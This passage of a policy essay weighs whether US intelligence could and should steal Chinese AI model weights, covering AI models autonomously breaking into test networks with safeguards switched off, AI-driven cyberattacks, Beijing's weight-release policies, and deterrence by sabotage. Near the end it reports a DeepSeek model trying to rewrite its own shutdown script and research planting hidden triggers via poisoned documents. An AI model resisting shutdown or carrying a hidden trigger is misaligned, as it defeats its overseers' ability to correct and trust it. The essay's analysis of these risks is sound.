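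Replacing American technology with Chinese products could do more. Chinese investigators blamed flaws in Microsoft Exchange for several of the break-ins they attributed to the United States, so a developer that stopped using Exchange would remove one common way into its network. The US government would also find it harder to pressure a Chinese supplier than an American one.

But Chinese software has flaws as well, and NightEagle reportedly spread through the update system of a Chinese security product. Rare software offers only limited protection, as RAND explains. Flaws in very common programs are hard to find because so many people look for them. A flaw in one company's own software may be easier to find, but it is useful against fewer targets, so a spy agency will normally prefer the common program. If it badly wants one company's weights, though, it can put the effort into studying whatever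 that company uses.

Chinese chips involve a similar trade-off. They avoid the risk of tampered American hardware, but a developer that switched to them would lose the confidential computing features of recent Nvidia chips unless the replacements had comparable ones. On balance, the move to domestic technology probably makes routine American hacking harder, but it is less likely to stop a top-priority operation.

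### AI models as hackers

Most of RAND's estimates date from a time when people did nearly all the work of breaking into a network. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* showed how much this has changed. The institute, a British government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to work out for itself how to reach a goal.

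As of April, the best result had come from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

Zero Energy is much harder. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer's network more closely than most tests do. The institute spent five months building it with outside security experts and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

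The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results came under favorable conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in detail. They matter to different degrees for the NSA:

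- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This would matter a lot for an ordinary criminal. An American intelligence agency might be able to get a version without them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords. They started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would start. The NSA has repeatedly obtained footholds in Chinese networks, so for this purpose the error makes the test more realistic.
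- The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding. This is the most important limitation, because a large and slow theft gives a security team days or weeks to act.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
- The models had no internet access, so the test can't show whether they could have moved a terabyte out to the internet without anyone noticing.

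*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a separate set of tests that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, called Elite. So GPT-6 Astra still failed against the best-protected targets in at least some tests, and it might also fail against a developer's most secure servers.

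Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real networks by accident during security tests in the summer of 2026. They usually used simple means, such as exposed passwords or keys. DeepSeek's open database contained secret keys of this kind.

### What this could mean for the NSA

The AI tests bear mainly on how many targets the NSA can handle. In 2011 the agency had too few people to make full use of its implants on some 60,000 machines. Attacking each machine once, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per attack, would cost about $10 million, less than 2 percent of the cost of GENIE, the program that ran the implants. Attacks on real networks would often cost more, and someone would still have to read the results. But with tools like these, the agency would have less need to choose between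 targets such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

AI models add less to a top-priority operation, because the NSA already had skilled hackers, knew of many undisclosed software flaws, and would have assigned its best people anyway. AI might let them work faster, which would help if the target were a model that its developer planned to publish in a month.

Little is publicly known about how US agencies use these models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, Thesis9 reports. None of this shows that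 the NSA has used an AI model to break into a Chinese company, but it would be surprising if the agency had ignored a tool that its own alliance considers so important.

China's security minister seems to expect the same. In the September 2026 article that named two American models, Chen Yixin wrote of a new phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI". According to Martin, Chen said that some countries and organizations could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into a path through a network and complete complex attacks, and that this seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure.

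Chen wrote this more than two months before the results on Zero Energy came out, but days after Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates in Hunan. If students can do this with a commercial model, the NSA can presumably do more.

### How far AI helps the defender

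AI also helps defenders find flaws. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Each fix may remove a secret flaw that the NSA was saving. RAND thought in 2024 that capable attackers had several unreported flaws available at any time, and those attackers may now have to replace them more often.

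A fix only helps a developer that installs it. Updating a server often means restarting it, so a company in the middle of an expensive training run has a good reason to wait. Attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong and look for machines that don't have it yet. AI lets them do this faster, so waiting is becoming more dangerous.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, mainly because attackers get clearer feedback. An attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI model can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders have no such clear signal, he argues, and a mistake can shut down the system they are protecting. A person therefore has to approve each important step, which slows them down. The institute's tests support his point about attackers, since the models did very well at a task with a clear measure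 of success.

Evidence from real attacks was slower to appear. In September 2026, experts had seen record numbers of fixes but no matching rise in attacks. By November 24, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a clear increase since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which is worse news for a company that leaves databases open than for one with good basic security.

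Chinese developers are in a better position than most defenders because they build capable models themselves. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability in 2025 and had since closed some of that gap, though its tests predate the latest American models. DeepSeek or Alibaba can use its own model to search its own network for vulnerabilities, with no safeguards and full access to the code. An outside attacker with a better model doesn't have that access, at least at first. The developer's advantage shrinks if the American model is a generation ahead, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows.

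A developer also doesn't need a clever AI system to limit the output of a few servers, keep backups offline and investigate any large transfer it can't explain. It does need to be willing to make its researchers wait for files and ask permission to copy them. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that "all defensive problems are political problems". At a company racing to release its next model before its rivals, researchers may well succeed in opposing these restrictions.

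## What stolen Chinese weights would be worth

Even a successful theft of Chinese weights might gain the United States very little. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model in December 2026, is Chinese and free to download, and American companies already sell better models. The value of a theft depends on what Chinese developers do not release, and on whether one of them ever overtakes the American companies.

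### How far behind the Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day when a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337 in early September. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

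The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time.

Other measures give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, however, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second only to Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

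These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. To measure the real gap, an American official would need to know what Moonshot and Alibaba are testing.

### Which models are closed

No leading Chinese developer appears to have stopped publishing weights altogether, but several now keep something back.

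| Developer | Position in late 2026 | What a thief could get that a downloader couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Flagship closed, some other models open | Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | Some models closed, others open | Its closed models |
| DeepSeek | Open, but its strongest future models need extra approval | Any model it decides to hold back |
| MiniMax | Public version of M4 lacks some capabilities | The withheld capabilities |
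| Moonshot AI | K3.1 Pro open 12 days after launch | Very little once the weights are out |
| Z.AI | Some models closed, others open | Its closed models |

Alibaba has made the clearest move toward closed weights. On November 16 it launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. It isn't clear that the weights are worth stealing, because Qwen4-Max might be worse at some tasks than a model that is already publicly available. In Alibaba's own charts, it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test but scored 48.5 on another, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

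DeepSeek's new policy could matter more in the long run. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a December 3 document in which the company promised to keep publishing weights, but separated the decision to publish a model's weights from the decision to offer it online. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. It can release a model under normal procedures if the model is weaker than the best open one in every area. If a model matches the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can release it only if the company's analysis shows a margin of safety.

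Under these rules, the DeepSeek models Washington would most want to see are the ones most likely to stay private. A model that matched the best American ones at hacking would face the strictest review.

Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported on December 8 that MiniMax had restricted some capabilities of its flagship M4 in the public release and would offer them to a few research institutions inside China. Those institutions would then have capabilities that foreign users did not.

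### Has Beijing restricted the release of weights?

The Chinese government has moved toward controls but has not cut off open releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that in the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offense under China's national security law. OODA Loop summarizes another report from July, which said the ministry was considering limits on foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models online.

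Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech that same month, and some observers took this to mean that open weights were safe from a crackdown. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed because Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the speech. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

A draft the ministry published in October would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that developers who want to publish restricted technology as open source would get a nearly automatic license. Installing a restricted model on foreign servers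 would count as an export.

The final rules may differ from the draft, but a registration requirement took effect at once. Under the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece by Catherine Thorbecke, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow of models if it chose to. Stopping it would make theft more worthwhile, because American agencies can now download most of what they would otherwise have to steal.

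### What would still be worth taking

Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument for or against the US stealing Chinese weights. The closest thing is *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony given to a congressional commission in April on why China might want to steal from American developers. Much of its reasoning also applies to American theft from Chinese developers.

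Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, used the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. The United States would likewise have to steal any Chinese model still in testing. ByteDance reportedly plans a model with 5 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026), and no outsider can test it yet.

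Military and government versions of Chinese models would be worth more to an intelligence agency than a slightly better chatbot. China's October draft would ban exports of AI agents that serve national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of core technology from models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft doesn't prove that such models already exist, but the government evidently expects them to.

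China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give the army access to commercial technology. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that no Chinese company could refuse an army request for access, though "practical friction" slows the army down. American analysts with the weights of a military model could test it for weeks, find out which inputs confuse it, and prepare to use them in a war. They could learn some of this from the open model it was built on, but not what the army had changed. However, the army probably wouldn't keep its version on the developer's servers.

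A developer's list of software flaws might be more useful than its model. Lohn said that American AI companies had become more tempting targets because they held thousands of newly discovered, unfixed flaws. MiniMax says M4 has found many serious flaws in widely used open-source software and has broken some published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. Those results would fit in a small file, and the NSA would want them both to attack other people's systems and to protect American ones.

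Training data could show how much Chinese developers relied on distillation. Plans and internal messages would be useful mostly as early warning.

### Why methods could be worth more than weights

A country with better models gains little from running a rival's worse ones, but it can still use the rival's training methods to improve its own models.

The more chips a developer has, the more it gains from a more efficient training method. Suppose a Chinese team found a way to train an equally good model with 20 percent less computing. A developer that spends $500 million on a training run would save $100 million by using it, while one that spends $5 billion would save $1 billion, or could use the extra computing to train a better model. Chinese developers have a strong reason to look for such methods because they are short of the best chips.

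Lohn makes a similar point about know-how. China has benefited from stolen blueprints, but the knowledge that turns blueprints into working machines is more useful, and much of it used to exist only in engineers' heads. Companies now write more of it down so that their AI agents can use it. This is probably happening fastest at AI developers, so a break-in there may yield more know-how than a few years ago.

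This argument has two problems. Chinese developers already publish many of their methods along with their weights, so a thief would gain only what they hold back. And the NSA doesn't train leading models, while US policy forbids it to steal trade secrets for the benefit of the companies that do, so a method that would save Google $1 billion might be worth almost nothing to the government.

### Early warning

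Advance knowledge of a rival's progress avoids both problems, because the government can act on it directly without having to give anyone a stolen product.

If the NSA had learned in the autumn of 2026 that MiniMax was testing a model that could break certain encryption schemes, the government could have told its departments to stop using those schemes before the model was released. A similar warning in late 2024 might have prevented the surprise over DeepSeek. Officials might also learn that a model they feared had performed poorly, and avoid an expensive overreaction.

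According to Remler's study, the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months after the models came out. Remler recommends publishing within 72 hours of release, which would still be later than a warning from inside the company. However, the agencies may already have classified assessments that he couldn't see.

An agency can get early warning by reading a developer's communications, the lowest grade of access. One email with a table of test results would be enough, and the NSA has stolen plenty of Chinese email. But the sender may exaggerate. Alibaba pitched Qwen4-Max as a leader in coding although its own charts were mixed, and engineers presumably exaggerate to their bosses as much as companies do to their customers. Weights would let American analysts run their own tests, so while the United States leads, the best use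 of stolen weights may be to check the claims in stolen emails.

### If a Chinese developer took the lead

Stolen weights would be worth much more if they came from the best model in the world. Suppose a Chinese developer finishes training a model that American companies will need six months to match. If the NSA steals the weights two months after training ends, the United States will have a model that good four months sooner than it otherwise would.

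The months gained equal the lead minus the delay. If the developer publishes the weights before the lead runs out, the gain ends on the day of publication.

| Months from end of training to completed theft | Months gained if the weights stay private | Months gained if the developer publishes after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

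A two-month delay is fairly short. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 at 10 megabits a second would take almost a month, and American engineers would then have to get it running without the developer's help. An intruder already inside the network could start sooner by copying unfinished versions during training.

Stealing the model would not teach the United States how to build the next one. If the Chinese developer finishes a second model six months after the first and is still six months ahead, the United States would have to steal again to catch up. By then, the developer may have closed off the access used in the first theft.

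This may underestimate the value of the weights, because a good enough model can help with AI research. American developers could use the stolen model to shorten the six months, if the law let them have it. The United States also has more chips, so it could run more copies of the model than its Chinese developer could. If the model were valuable mainly for research, a thief with twice as many chips might get more out of it in four months than the developer did in six.

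None of this applies in December 2026, because the best measured Chinese model is about three months behind. The lead in the formula is negative, so even an instant theft would gain no time.

### Would mutual theft make a lead less dangerous?

If China and the United States could each steal the other's best model, neither could keep an advantage for long. In the example above, the Chinese developer would have the model to itself for two months instead of six. Both governments might feel less pressure to race, because a shorter lead would be less useful and would pose less of a threat to the other country.

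*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known argument of this type. It argues that rivals would sabotage any country's bid to dominate the world through AI, and calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly damage the training run and, if that failed, attack the data centers.

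Spying supports this kind of deterrence even when nobody steals weights, because a government has to know about a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Sabotage can also stop a rival from ever getting the model, whereas after a theft both sides have it.

Theft is a poor basis for a stable balance because neither side can count on it. A country can see and test its own missiles, but the NSA can't be sure that the file it copied is the developer's best model, or that it will be able to copy the next one. It also can't test its access too often to reassure officials in Washington, because each use risks discovery. And if American access is meant to discourage Beijing from racing, Beijing has to know about it, and Chinese engineers will then start looking for the intruder.

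US intelligence could also lose access when it matters most, because a developer with an unusually powerful model has a strong reason to tighten its security and can use the model to do so. In MiniMax's tests, M4 managed to attack the company's own infrastructure, which prompted the company to strengthen its defenses. Those changes could have shut out an American intruder who had been inside for a year, even if MiniMax never detected the intrusion.

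The stolen copy might be out of date, or someone might have tampered with it. Lohn cited research in which as few as 250 planted documents put a hidden trigger in a model, and said Anthropic had used software to poison models built to copy its own. A Chinese developer that suspected a theft could leave a doctored model where the thief would find it. The NSA could test its copy, but testers can easily miss a trigger if they don't know what sets it off.

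A stolen model could also misbehave without any tampering. The weights don't include the filters that run on a developer's servers. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters, compared with 12 percent with them. An agency would have to be careful about connecting such a model to important systems.

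Mutual theft would also help whichever side is behind, which is currently China. The United States therefore has more to lose if both countries' weights are easy to steal. It would do better to protect its own models than to rely on stealing China's, although it could try to do both.
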